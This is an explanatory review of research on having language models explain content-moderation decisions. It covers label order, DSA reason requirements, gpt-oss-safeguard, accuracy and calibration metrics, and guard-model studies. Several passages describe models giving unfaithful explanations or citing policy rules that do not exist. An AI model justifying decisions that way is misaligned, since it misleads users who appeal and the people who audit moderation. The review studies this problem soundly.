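# Asking Language Models to Explain Moderation Decisions: Effects on Accuracy and Invented Policy Content

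## How language models apply written rules, and why they are asked for reasons

Content moderation is deciding which posts may stay on an online service and what to do about the rest. Large services have long automated part of this with classifiers, programs that learn to sort posts from thousands of examples that people have sorted. A newer method uses a general-purpose language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The service gives its written rules and a post to the model, asks whether the post breaks a rule, and often asks for the reason.

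Services have good reasons to ask a model to explain its decision, and asking takes one more line in the prompt. It may also change the decision. Researchers have found that asking for an explanation can make decisions better or worse, and that some explanations cite rules the service never wrote.

### The policy in the prompt

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) contrasts an older method of moderation with a newer one that is starting to replace it. In the older method, annotators label a large set of posts according to the service's guidelines, and engineers train a classifier on those labels. The classifier is never given the policy (the written rules a model is to apply), as *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) points out. It learns the rules from what the forbidden examples have in common, so engineers must retrain it when a rule changes. In the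 newer method, the policy is in the language model's prompt, and a moderator can change a rule by editing a sentence.

This convenience has drawbacks. Palla and colleagues note that a large labelled dataset reduces the effect of individual annotators' mistakes, whereas a prompt has to convey the whole policy by itself, and even using bullet points instead of paragraphs can change the output. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, add that the model's developer can set other instructions that take priority over the policy.

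Suppose a gardening forum has this policy:

1. Do not insult another member.
2. Do not offer goods or services for sale. You may give things away.
3. Do not post another person's address or phone number.

A member writes, "Marta has tomato seedlings to give away. Ring her on 555 0142." The post breaks rule 3. It nearly breaks rule 2 but does not, because the seedlings are free.

The forum's software puts the policy, the post, and an instruction about the form of the answer into the prompt, in that order. The model then writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. When the next token is the label (the model's decision, here "violates" or "allowed"), the outcome depends on the probability of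 each word at that point. No separate step looks up rule 3 or checks the answer against it.

### Three ways to ask

The closing instruction can take three forms.

| Form | Instruction | Possible output |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | Answer "violates" or "allowed" and nothing else. | violates |
| Label first | Answer "violates" or "allowed", then explain why. | violates. The post gives Marta's phone number, which rule 3 forbids. |
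| Explanation first | Explain how the rules apply, then answer "violates" or "allowed". | The seedlings are free, so rule 2 does not apply. The post gives another person's phone number, which rule 3 forbids. violates |

The order of the label and the explanation matters because each token depends on the text before it. If the label comes first, the explanation cannot influence it, although the request for an explanation still can, because it is in the prompt. If the explanation comes first, it is part of the text the model uses to compute the label. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to work through a problem in steps before answering, is one form of explanation-first prompting.

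An "explanation" here is free text in which the model gives a reason for its label. This text does not have to match the policy. A model could write that Marta's number may stay because the policy permits contact details when their owner agrees. The forum's policy has no such exception, though many real policies do. The exception is therefore invented policy content, which means a rule, clause, definition or exception that the explanation attributes to the policy but that the policy does not contain.

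A verbatim quote is easier to check, since software can search the policy for the quoted words. A match proves that the words are in the policy, but not that they apply. In *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) had GPT-4.1 sort passages from the terms of 31 online services into the categories of an EU database, and required a verbatim quote and a short summary of the reasoning for every match. One of the researchers then read 60 passages to which the model had assigned at least one category, and found no fitting category in 23 of them. Some of those disagreements may be the reader's error, since only one person judged the passages, but requiring a quote did not ensure that the model chose a category that applied.

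A reasoning model is trained to write a long working-out before it answers, separate from any explanation the prompt requests. Even when a prompt asks only for a label, a reasoning model writes this working-out first, whereas an ordinary instruction-tuned model (a language model trained further to follow written requests) may go straight to the label.

None of these texts is guaranteed to be a faithful explanation, meaning one that reports what caused the model to choose the label. The model might flag Marta's post because "ring her on" resembles the wording of advertisements, and then cite rule 3. That explanation would be right about the policy but would misstate why the model flagged the post.

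### Why services want reasons

European law gives hosting services a motive to ask models for reasons. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, in the text from the Council of the EU, requires these services to give affected users a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when they restrict a post because it is illegal or against their terms. The duty covers removal, demotion, loss of payments and account suspension. When a service relies on its own terms, the statement must cite the contractual ground and explain why the post is incompatible with it. The statement must also give the facts and circumstances relied on, disclose any use of automated means, and explain how to contest the decision. Deceptive bulk advertising is exempt.

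If the gardening forum told a user only that "you broke our rules", it would give no ground for its decision, and if it cited a ban on giving away seedlings, it would be citing a rule that does not exist. Article 17 makes the service responsible for the statement but doesn't specify who or what must draft it, or require the label and the reason to come from the same prompt. The service doesn't need to send a statement for posts it leaves alone, so it could ask a model to label every post and to explain only the decisions it acts on.

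The statement has to be precise enough for the user to appeal. Under Article 20, users of online platforms have at least six months to complain, and the platform may not decide the complaint solely by automated means. Users challenged 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems in about two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). That total suggests how many people may have to dispute a stated reason, though it does not measure how often a language model was at fault.

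Stated reasons are also used to audit moderation decisions. Online platforms must send their statements of reasons to a public database, which leaves out the moderated content, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. An outsider can therefore check whether a cited rule appears in the platform's terms, but cannot see from the database whether the post broke it. The statements also give little detail. Ranucci and colleagues, drawing on earlier studies, report that over 99.8% of statements cite a breach of the platform's own terms and that the free-text explanations are often formulaic. Data quality was still on the agenda when the Commission met the largest platforms on 2 December 2026, according to its *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*.

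According to the survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), generated explanations are mainly meant to help human moderators judge faster, more accurately and more consistently, partly by pointing them to the relevant clauses. An explanation that points to the wrong clause would work against this aim.

Huang (2024), in *Content Moderation by LLM*, separates easy cases, where nearly everyone agrees on the answer, from hard ones, where the facts are unclear, the rules are vague or values conflict. He argues that easy cases call for speed and accuracy. In hard cases people may never agree on the correct label, so he thinks a service earns acceptance by justifying its decisions well and letting users take part. On this view an explanation can be worth having even if it leaves accuracy unchanged. But it must deal properly with the facts and rules of the case, which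 invented policy content does not do, however well it reads. Neumann and colleagues are more cautious, arguing that language models cannot be accountable for moderation decisions and should only assist the people who make them.

### gpt-oss-safeguard

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model made for this task. It comes in two sizes, and anyone may download and modify it. It is a guard model, which means it was trained specifically to label content as safe or unsafe. Many guard models have a fixed list of forbidden categories, but gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy from the user along with the content and returns a conclusion and its reasoning.

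OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written with ROOST, a group that builds open-source safety tools, recommends putting the policy in the system message, which holds standing instructions, and the post in the user message. The policy should have four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for violating and permitted content, and examples near the boundary. Early tests suggested that policies work best at 400 to 600 tokens, although the model can give reasonable output with policies of about 10,000 tokens. Putting several policies in one prompt slightly reduces accuracy.

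The guide offers three output formats. The shortest is a single character, 0 or 1. A longer one adds the identifier of the rule broken. The most detailed includes a list of rules, a confidence level and a one-sentence rationale, and for this format OpenAI advises asking the model to "decide, then justify briefly". The label therefore comes before the rationale in the visible output. But gpt-oss-safeguard is a reasoning model, so it also writes out its reasoning in a separate channel before the formatted answer. The rationale need not match that earlier reasoning.

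OpenAI writes in its guide that the model "reasons more carefully" when the prompt requires a rationale, and that this often catches nuances simpler formats miss. The guide gives no figures for the claim, so it is best read as a developer's advice.

OpenAI says the model follows an approach the company first developed for Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that it trained by rewarding judgements that matched those of human experts. OpenAI does not describe any reward for reasoning that reports the policy correctly. Such training should favour reasoning that leads to the right label, whether or not it describes the policy accurately.

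gpt-oss-safeguard beat the larger gpt-5-thinking, a leading model of 2025, on OpenAI's internal test, which counted an answer as correct only if the model labeled the content correctly under every policy in the prompt. But OpenAI noted that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still label more accurately, and that gpt-oss-safeguard is slow and expensive to run on all content. OpenAI therefore uses small classifiers to choose which content the model reviews. The model was still in use in March 2026, when OpenAI published ready-made policies for it in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

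### How to tell whether the labels got better

Most posts on most services break no rule, which makes better performance surprisingly hard to define. Suppose 30 of 1,000 posts break a rule. With a prompt that asks only for a label, a model catches 20 of the 30 and wrongly flags 20 allowed posts. When the prompt also asks for an explanation, the model catches 22 and wrongly flags 50.

| Measure | Meaning | Label only | With explanation |
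|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of flagged posts that break a rule | 20/40 = 0.50 | 22/72 = 0.31 |
| Recall | Share of rule-breaking posts that the model flags | 20/30 = 0.67 | 22/30 = 0.73 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Accuracy | Share of all posts with the correct label | 970/1,000 = 97.0% | 942/1,000 = 94.2% |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of recall and the share of allowed posts left alone | 0.82 | 0.84 |

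By accuracy and F1 the explanation did harm. By balanced accuracy it helped.

The two measures disagree because they use different denominators. Balanced accuracy averages the model's accuracy on the 30 rule-breaking posts, called recall, with its accuracy on the 970 allowed ones. Catching two more of the 30 raises recall by 6.7 percentage points, while wrongly flagging 30 more of the 970 lowers the other figure by only 3.1. F1 ignores the allowed posts that the model correctly left alone, so those 30 false flags weigh heavily against at most 30 correct ones. Whether two more catches justify wrongly flagging 30 more members, an error called over-flagging, depends on what the rule is for. A forum would probably refuse that trade for rule 2, but might accept it for threats of violence. Huang likewise describes the choice between precision and recall as a choice of values.

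Accuracy is the least informative of the five measures here. A program that labelled every post "allowed" would also score 97.0%, the same as the label-only prompt, without catching any violations. The same problem arose in Ranucci and colleagues' test on real data, where only 3.8% of the passage-and-category pairs were true matches. Their classifier reached an accuracy of 0.940 with an F1 of 0.351, while answering "no match" every time would have given an accuracy of about 0.962.

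The mix of posts in the test set can also reverse the result. Suppose the imaginary model catches rule-breaking posts and wrongly flags allowed ones at the same rates as before, but researchers test it on 500 posts of each kind. With the explanation, F1 now rises from 0.79 to 0.82 and accuracy from 82% to 84%, whereas both fall on the forum's own mix of posts.

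## How a request for an explanation can change the label

Any change in these measures starts with a change in the probabilities the software uses to pick the label. Asking for an explanation can shift those probabilities in several ways, and which ones are possible depends on whether the label or the explanation comes first.

### When the label comes first

When a prompt asks for the label before the explanation, the explanation comes too late to change the label. Ye and Durrett (2022) make this point in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* about tests in which the model always chose the most likely next token. It also holds when the model samples tokens according to their probabilities, as long as it fixes each token before generating the next.

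Asking for an explanation can still affect the label because it changes the prompt, whether by adding a line, changing the output format, or adding explanations to the solved examples. Ye and Durrett tested the last of these changes on models that are now several generations old. On one set of artificial reading questions, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 answered 72.0% correctly when the examples had no explanations and 81.1% when each example had an explanation after its answer. The model's own explanations also came after its answers, so they cannot have caused the gain. The accuracy of three other models barely changed on the same questions.

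The label can, however, influence the explanation. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) built questions that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered wrongly and then justified with a false claim. ChatGPT could identify 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 could identify 87%, so a lack of knowledge does not fully explain the false claims.

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it answers, even when the answer begins with the label, and a request for an explanation may change that reasoning. The points below about explanations that come before the label therefore also apply to reasoning models.

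### When the explanation comes first

With an explanation-first prompt, the model could write many different explanations of the same post, and each could lead to a different label. The overall probability of a label is therefore an average over all of them:

P(label | post) = Σᵣ P(r | post) × P(label | post, r)

Here r is one possible explanation, P(r | post) is the probability that the model writes it, and P(label | post, r) is the probability of the label once that explanation is in the text. The formula omits the policy and the instructions because they stay the same.

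Suppose a member of the gardening forum offers to swap a spare greenhouse for a rotavator. Rule 2 forbids offering goods for sale and allows giving them away, but it does not mention swaps. To keep the calculation short, assume that the model can write only three explanations and that the forum removes any post labelled "violates".

| Explanation | Probability that the model writes it | Probability of removal after it | Product |
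|---|---|---|---|
| A swap is a kind of sale. | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.3600 |
| No money changes hands, so this is not a sale. | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.0350 |
| The rules do not mention swaps, so the post may stay. | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.0125 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.4075 |

The overall probability of removal is about 0.41, so the post should stay. But if the model writes the most likely explanation, which is the first, it will then remove the post with probability 0.90. The two explanations that favour keeping the post have a combined probability of 0.60, but each is less likely than the first.

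One remedy is majority voting, which means running the model several times with random picking and taking the most frequent answer (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*). Each run in the example removes the post with probability 0.4075. A vote over five runs removes it about 33% of the time, and a vote over 101 runs about 3% of the time. Voting recovers the label that the model favours on average, which may still be wrong. If the average probability of removal had been 0.59, a vote over 101 runs would have removed the post about 97% of the time, even if the forum's moderators allowed swaps.

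The label-only probability need not equal this average over explanations, because the model computes it directly from a different prompt. For the greenhouse post, it might be 0.2 or 0.7.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how the probabilities change when an explanation comes first. They had models score chatbot responses from 1 to 9 and recorded the probability of every score. For both models whose spread they report, the probabilities were more concentrated after a brief explanation. When GPT-4o scored single responses from one test set, the standard deviation fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale of 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues interpret this as the model committing to one line of reasoning, which fits the formula. They took each measurement after a single explanation, so it shows the probabilities for one r and leaves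 out any disagreement between explanations.

### The number of possible answers

The formula shows how an explanation can change a label, but not whether the new label is more likely to be correct. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) propose in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* that this depends on how many answers the model has to choose between.

They treat a task as sorting inputs into m classes after training on D examples. The inputs vary in d independent ways, a number called the intrinsic dimension. Under their assumptions, the error grows in proportion to

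m^(2/d) × D^(−1/d)

The number of classes, m, matters for two reasons. If the classes share the D examples equally, more classes means fewer examples of each, so a new input tends to lie further from the nearest example of its own class. That distance grows as m^(1/d). More classes also have to fit into the same space, so they lie closer together and the model's probabilities must change more sharply between neighbouring inputs. This contributes a second factor of m^(1/d), making the product m^(2/d).

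Now suppose a model reaches one of N answers through several smaller choices, with m₁ options at the first step, m₂ at the second and so on. The sizes of the steps multiply to N, but the errors at the steps roughly add up. Leaving out a shared constant, the comparison is between

- one direct choice: N^(2/d)
- a series of steps: m₁^(2/d) + m₂^(2/d) + …

Steps reduce the error when the sum is smaller than the direct term. For a fixed N, the sum is smallest when every step has the same number of options, ideally m* = e^(d/2). Nadgir and colleagues use "thinking" to mean taking more steps than the task needs. Thinking increases the error if the original steps have fewer than m* options, and reduces it, up to a certain length, if they have more.

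The table applies these formulas to two moderation decisions, with two values of d. The two figures in each row can be compared only with each other, because the constant changes with d.

| Decision | d | Direct choice | In two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Violates" or "allowed" | 3 | 1.59 | 2.52 |
| "Violates" or "allowed" | 6.45 | 1.24 | 2.23 |
| One of 36 rules | 3 | 10.90 | 6.60 |
| One of 36 rules | 6.45 | 3.04 | 3.49 |

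A choice between two answers cannot be broken into smaller choices, so a second step only adds another chance of error. The theory predicts harm whenever d is above about 1.4, which must include almost any collection of posts. For the 36 rules, the model first picks one of six groups and then one of the six rules in it. This helps at d = 3 and hurts at d = 6.45, because two equal steps help only if the number of answers, N, is greater than 2^d, which is 8 for d = 3 and about 87 for d = 6.45. An explanation may therefore not help even when there are dozens of rules. Nadgir and colleagues got the value 6.45 by fitting their formula to an image classifier, and they acknowledge that d may be hard to measure for a real task.

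The prediction for yes-or-no decisions may also be wrong because the theory assumes that members of a class resemble one another, while "violates" covers insults, sales and phone numbers. When Nadgir and colleagues grouped images into classes at random, the error no longer followed their formula. A long policy with only two labels may fall outside the theory for the same reason, in which case finding the relevant rule first could still help.

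The theory remains a hypothesis for moderation, because the evidence for it comes from artificial tasks and mathematics. In small models trained on logic puzzles, extra steps hurt performance when each step had few options and helped when each had many. On most sets of mathematics problems, two larger models made the fewest errors when their reasoning was of intermediate length, though Nadgir and colleagues do not regard this as proof that an optimal length exists.

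### Early errors that carry forward

Writing an explanation can also lead the model to the wrong label. Suppose a member offers free compost, and the model begins its explanation with "The member is selling compost." Rule 2 then seems to apply, so the model is likely to choose "violates."

Experiments outside moderation show that an error planted in a model's reasoning can change its final answer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took step-by-step solutions that had led Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small instruction-tuned model, to correct answers. They altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The altered step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. In the rest, the model ignored or corrected the error. Because the mathematics errors were of a different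 kind from those in the other tasks, Jia and Mu also compared number errors alone, which carried through to the answer 16 times as often in hard arithmetic as in school mathematics. If moderation works the same way, a misread fact should be most likely to produce a wrong label on posts that are already difficult for the model.

Liao and colleagues found a much larger effect in reasoning models on competition mathematics. They took the text of a correct solution, removed the sentences that stated the answer, and placed the rest at the start of the model's reasoning. In one version they also changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 94.8% of the problems when the planted text contained the correct number and 28.5% when it contained the wrong one. For Qwen3-8B the figures were 71.4% and 37.0%. Jia and Mu tested the same DeepSeek model and found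 it more resistant to planted errors than Gemma. Liao and colleagues may have found a larger effect because their problems were harder and their planted text was close to a complete solution.

Errors that were not planted also tend to cluster. In tasks that require keeping track of a changing state, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. This is weaker evidence that one mistake leads to another than a test with a planted error would give, since a hard problem could cause both mistakes. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examines questions about images that a model answered wrongly. On average, the correct option was slightly ahead before the reasoning began, but the wrong one was ahead a quarter of the way through and stayed ahead. Because the analysis covers only wrong answers, it cannot show how often a model recovers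 from a bad start.

Reasoning models often write passages that check their earlier steps, and researchers disagree about how much these checks help. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites some work suggesting that they stop the reasoning from collapsing, and other work that found they mostly confirm the first answer and rarely change it.

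### The cost of an output format

A service that asks for an explanation often asks for the label and the reason in separate fields, so that its software can store each one. Some researchers propose that producing this format uses capacity the model needs for the task itself.

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) compared free-form answers with answers in four formats, including JSON, a standard notation for named fields. They tested six models that anyone can download on mathematics, science and logic. Of 144 comparisons, 72 showed a significant loss of accuracy and four a significant gain. Most of the loss came from asking for the format in the prompt, which lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average. Constrained decoding, in which software lets the model write only outputs of a permitted form, accounted for another 1.6. Three newer commercial models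 lost little or no accuracy from the request alone.

A longer, more demanding prompt could lower accuracy even if the output format had no effect. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, controlled for this by comparing JSON output with the same detailed analysis in ordinary prose. On hard mathematics problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 88.7% with a simple step-by-step prompt, 80.7% with the detailed prose prompt and 52.5% with JSON. The stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with all three. On easy mathematics, format made no significant difference for any model.

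Haiku's result is poor evidence of competition for capacity, because Fan attributes much of the drop to answers that hit the length limit. The limit may also explain why Lee and colleagues found no loss for the same model on another set of mathematics problems. The older GPT-4o-mini is a better example because it lost 28 points even when the length limit was four times as high. The loss is therefore well established for some models on hard problems, but competition for capacity is still a proposed cause.

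Neither study tested moderation. The closest task was Fan's set of multiple-choice questions in law, physics and philosophy. In a single run, GPT-4o-mini scored 19.3 points lower with JSON and GPT-4o scored 10.7 points lower, while both Claude models scored slightly higher. Fan also cites a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

A format can have a simpler effect by changing the order of the output. If software requires the label field before the reason field, the model gives the label first, even if its instructions ask it to reason before deciding. A format may also leave no room for reasoning. When Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to submit its answer as input to a software function, the model generally wrote no working beforehand. Its accuracy on the hard mathematics problems was 10%, compared with 60% for free-form answers.

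### Loss of a usable confidence score

A service can use the label's probability as a confidence score. It might remove posts that score above 0.95, send those between 0.50 and 0.95 to a human moderator, and leave the rest alone. This works only if the model's mistakes tend to score lower than its correct decisions.

Writing an explanation first can make the model's score misleading. In the greenhouse example, the score for "violates" is 0.90 after the first explanation, but the average over all explanations is 0.41. The 0.90 measures how well "violates" follows from that one explanation, without factoring in how easily the model could have written a different one.

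In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) studied how reasoning affects models that label text as safe or unsafe. They interrupted a model after each token of its reasoning and measured the probability of "unsafe". For one safe text, it rose from 9% to 99% as the reasoning went on. Across whole test sets, scores after reasoning clustered near 0 and 1, whether the label was right or wrong.

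Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning improved the overall accuracy of a guard model based on Llama-3-8B but made it catch far fewer unsafe texts when few false flags were allowed. At the ordinary threshold of 0.5, the model with reasoning caught 76.9% of unsafe texts but wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe ones. When the researchers raised the threshold until it flagged at most 1% of safe texts, it caught only 13.8% of unsafe ones, compared with 40.0% without reasoning under the same limit. A service that takes the model's label as final may therefore benefit from reasoning, while one that needs very few false flags may do worse with it.

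Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested why reasoning makes a model's confidence a worse guide to whether its answer is right, using models that answer questions about images. They suspected that the answer appears in the reasoning before the model formally states it, which makes the answer highly probable whether or not it is right. They blanked out the answer wherever it appeared in the reasoning and recomputed the confidence scores. On a scale where 1 means that confidence separates right from wrong answers perfectly and 0 means that it does no better than chance, the scores rated 0.498 without reasoning and 0.141 with it. Blanking out the answer raised the rating to 0.475, while blanking out the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. This is direct evidence for the mechanism, but it does not come from moderation tasks.

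A service can get a different score by running the model several times and counting how often the answers agree. In the greenhouse example, the share of runs that end in removal would approach 0.41, the average that can't be seen from a single explanation. Welch and colleagues found that agreement across ten runs usually remained a good guide when the model reasoned first. The rating for agreement rose from 0.345 to 0.684 on visual mathematics problems, but fell from 0.525 to 0.264 on identifying breeds of cats and dogs. Identifying breeds is a plain sorting task, and reasoning did not improve accuracy on it, so agreement may be less dependable for simple moderation decisions too.

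The results differ again when the model states its confidence in words. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that the stated confidence of reasoning models matched their actual accuracy better than that of comparable models without reasoning. Chegini and colleagues also found that reasoning improved stated confidence. With at most 1% of safe texts flagged, reasoning raised the share of unsafe texts that the reasoning model QwQ-32B caught using stated confidence from 10.0% to 15.5%. But using label probabilities with reasoning switched off caught 30.6%. An ordinary instruction-tuned model can provide both a label probability and an explanation if the prompt asks for the label first, because the software can record the probability before the explanation begins.

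## Accuracy with and without an explanation

An explanation could therefore raise or lower accuracy, depending on which of these effects is strongest. A clean test would give one model the same policy and posts twice, with and without a request for an explanation. Moderation studies usually change something else too, such as the solved examples in the prompt or the model's training, which makes it harder to tell how the explanation affected accuracy.

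### When the explanation follows the label

*Using Foundation Models to Detect Policy Violations with Minimal Supervision* (Mittal, Gupta and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google, reports one of the closest tests with a written policy in the prompt. It used FLAN-U-PaLM, an instruction-tuned model with 540 billion parameters. The prompt began with a short policy on toxic comments in numbered clauses, one of which forbade humiliating a conversation partner. A few solved examples followed, each with a comment, a yes-or-no answer, a one-sentence explanation, the clause that applied and the offending words. The model then had to respond to a new comment with the same parts in the same order.

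The test set held 5,000 comments, half of them toxic. Mittal and colleagues compared the full prompt with versions that lacked some part of it:

| Prompt | Toxic comments caught | Other comments left alone | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 0.774 | 0.835 | 0.805 |
| Answers only (no explanation, clause or offending words) | 0.764 | 0.808 | 0.786 |
| Solved examples without the policy, explanations or clauses | 0.734 | 0.826 | 0.780 |
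| Section headings in place of markup tags | 0.727 | 0.861 | 0.794 |
| Policy without solved examples | 0.731 | 0.870 | 0.801 |

The full prompt caught about 25 more of the 2,500 toxic comments than the answers-only prompt did, and it wrongly flagged about 68 fewer non-toxic comments. Most of the gain came from the drop in false positives.

A difference of 0.019 is small enough to raise the question of chance. If p₁ and p₂ are the two shares in the table, each measured on 2,500 comments, the standard error of balanced accuracy (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) is

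½ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/2,500 + p₂(1 − p₂)/2,500)

The standard error is 0.0056 for the full prompt and 0.0058 for answers only. If the two runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.0056² + 0.0058²), or about 0.008. The observed difference is 2.4 times as large, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.003 to 0.035. However, both runs used the same comments and probably failed on many of the same ones, which would make the true standard error smaller. The calculation accounts for chance variation in which comments were in the test, but not in how the researchers worded each prompt, which can matter nearly as much. For example, replacing the markup tags with headings, a change unrelated to asking for reasons, lowered accuracy by 0.011.

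Because the label came first, the gain must come from the prompt. Mittal and colleagues removed the explanations, the cited clauses and the offending words from it all at once, so the clauses or the words may have helped more than the explanations did. In the last row of the table, the policy with no examples scored 0.801, almost as high as the full prompt. Examples that gave only answers seem to have made the model slightly worse, and the added reasons seem to have made up for it.

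Putting the label first also gave the researchers a usable score. The model's first token was nearly always "Yes" or "No", so they could compare the probability of "Yes" with the comment's average human rating. The correlation was 0.64, and it rose to 0.81 after they tuned the prompt on 5,000 labelled comments. They suggest sending only the comments with middling scores to people. However, the score was sensitive to formatting. When they deleted the spaces around the markup tags, the probability spread to tokens that joined "Yes" or "No" to the next character, and the correlation disappeared (−0.09).

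The tuning used only labels, with no example explanations. Yet in the cases the researchers examined, whenever tuning changed a label, the explanation changed to support the new label, as expected when the label comes before the explanation.

*Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024), a later Google study, gave two PaLM 2 models one of four Google policies and asked whether a comment violated it. Some prompts contained five solved examples. In a variant the paper calls a form of chain-of-thought prompting, the examples also listed a few keywords after the answer, but the model wrote no reasoning and produced only a single token, "Yes" or "No". Each test used 10,000 comments that broke the policy and 10,000 that broke no policy. The percentages below are accuracy against the decisions of Google's trained raters.

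| Policy | Smaller model, examples only | Smaller model, with keywords | Larger model, examples only | Larger model, with keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 90.1 | 89.9 | 90.3 | 90.3 |
| Violent extremism | 85.6 | 86.9 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| Harassment | 84.0 | 84.8 | 86.2 | 86.1 |
| Election misinformation | 97.5 | 97.3 | 98.7 | 98.4 |

Keywords changed accuracy by between −0.3 and +1.3 percentage points. Thomas and colleagues attribute a 6.2-point gain to keywords for the smaller model on violent extremism, but they compared the keyword prompt with a prompt that had no examples. The examples alone account for about five of those points.

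Accuracy can also stay the same while the kinds of error change. With keywords, the larger model caught 91.3% of the violent extremist comments, up from 88.9%, but left alone 87.3% of the allowed ones, down from 89.7%. The two changes cancelled out only because half the comments in the test broke the policy.

The keywords were more useful to people. When a model highlighted relevant passages for Google's human raters, the raters' precision and recall rose by 9 to 11 points. So a reason can improve the final decision even when it doesn't improve the model's own label.

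In some studies, asking for an explanation cannot affect the label because the request comes after the model has chosen it. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) first collected the model's decision, then asked in a further message for an explanation and quotations from the policy.

### When the model works out its answer first

Guard models allow a different comparison because developers can train them either to write out their reasoning before the label or to give the label immediately. Like an explanation written first, this reasoning can influence the label.

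Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model from Meta, to make moderation decisions both with and without written reasoning. Half of its training examples included reasoning, and a marker in the prompt selected the mode. They also trained separate models for each mode. They measured F1 on standard tests of unsafe text, most of it written to or by chatbots, and on two sets of tests that supplied their own policies.

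| Model and mode | Standard safety tests | Supplied policies |
|---|---|---|
| Two-mode model, label at once | 0.847 | 0.855 |
| Two-mode model, working-out first | 0.846 | 0.868 |
| Separate model, label at once | 0.832 | 0.845 |
| Separate model, working-out first | 0.841 | 0.878 |
| Separate model, one sentence of working-out | 0.841 | 0.854 |

The first two rows are the cleanest comparison because the same trained model produced both. Written reasoning made no difference to the score on the standard tests. On the supplied policies it raised the score by 0.013. The whole gain came from one set, which rose from 0.832 to 0.865 and covers settings where the usual assumptions about safety do not apply, such as slurs in a game. The score on the other set, which includes bans on giving tax or financial advice, fell from 0.877 to 0.870.

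The length of the reasoning also mattered only on the supplied policies. Full reasoning averaged about 15 sentences, and a single sentence did as well on the standard tests but scored 0.024 lower on the supplied policies. The contrast between the two kinds of test was sharper for two models without guard training. DeepSeek-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, scored 0.090 lower than the ordinary Llama model on the standard tests and 0.048 higher on the supplied policies, though the two models differ in much more than whether they reason.

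*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) also found no benefit from reasoning on standard tests. Na trained each base model twice on the 127,465 examples used to train GuardReasoner, a guard model that reasons before it answers, once with the reasoning and the label and once with the label alone. Llama-3.2-1B's average F1 (out of 100) was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without, a difference well within the variation between training runs. T5-base, a smaller model of an older design, scored 72.97 with reasoning and 80.02 without. Na gives less weight to this result because he thinks that design has particular trouble reaching a label after generating a long text.

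The same-size version of GuardReasoner itself scored 82.05, which is 0.63 higher than Na's label-only model. Its developers used a further stage of training, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of reasoning alone. It does suggest that the whole procedure gained little on these tests.

Na argues that the guard model chooses its label before it reasons. He had the model write its reasoning several times for each text, and the majority label differed from the original on only 5.08% of the texts. He also trained a simple classifier to read the label from the model's internal state at the end of the reasoning. Its average confidence was the same, about 0.67, when he applied it to the state near the beginning. The first finding is limited evidence for his claim, because the labels would also rarely change if the reasoning consistently determined them. The second is more direct evidence,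 but it comes from one small guard model that answers the same fixed questions about every text.

Two more results suggest that a model can label well without writing anything. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a guard model that learned from a reasoning model but replaces the written reasoning with internal calculations. The guard model had a higher F1 than the reasoning model in six of nine settings. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested Jev, which reads a policy and returns only a choice and its probability. Jev was competitive with specialised or previously published systems on five moderation benchmarks. Mazzoni and Failla did not test the same model with explanations, so their result does not show whether explanations would have helped or hurt.

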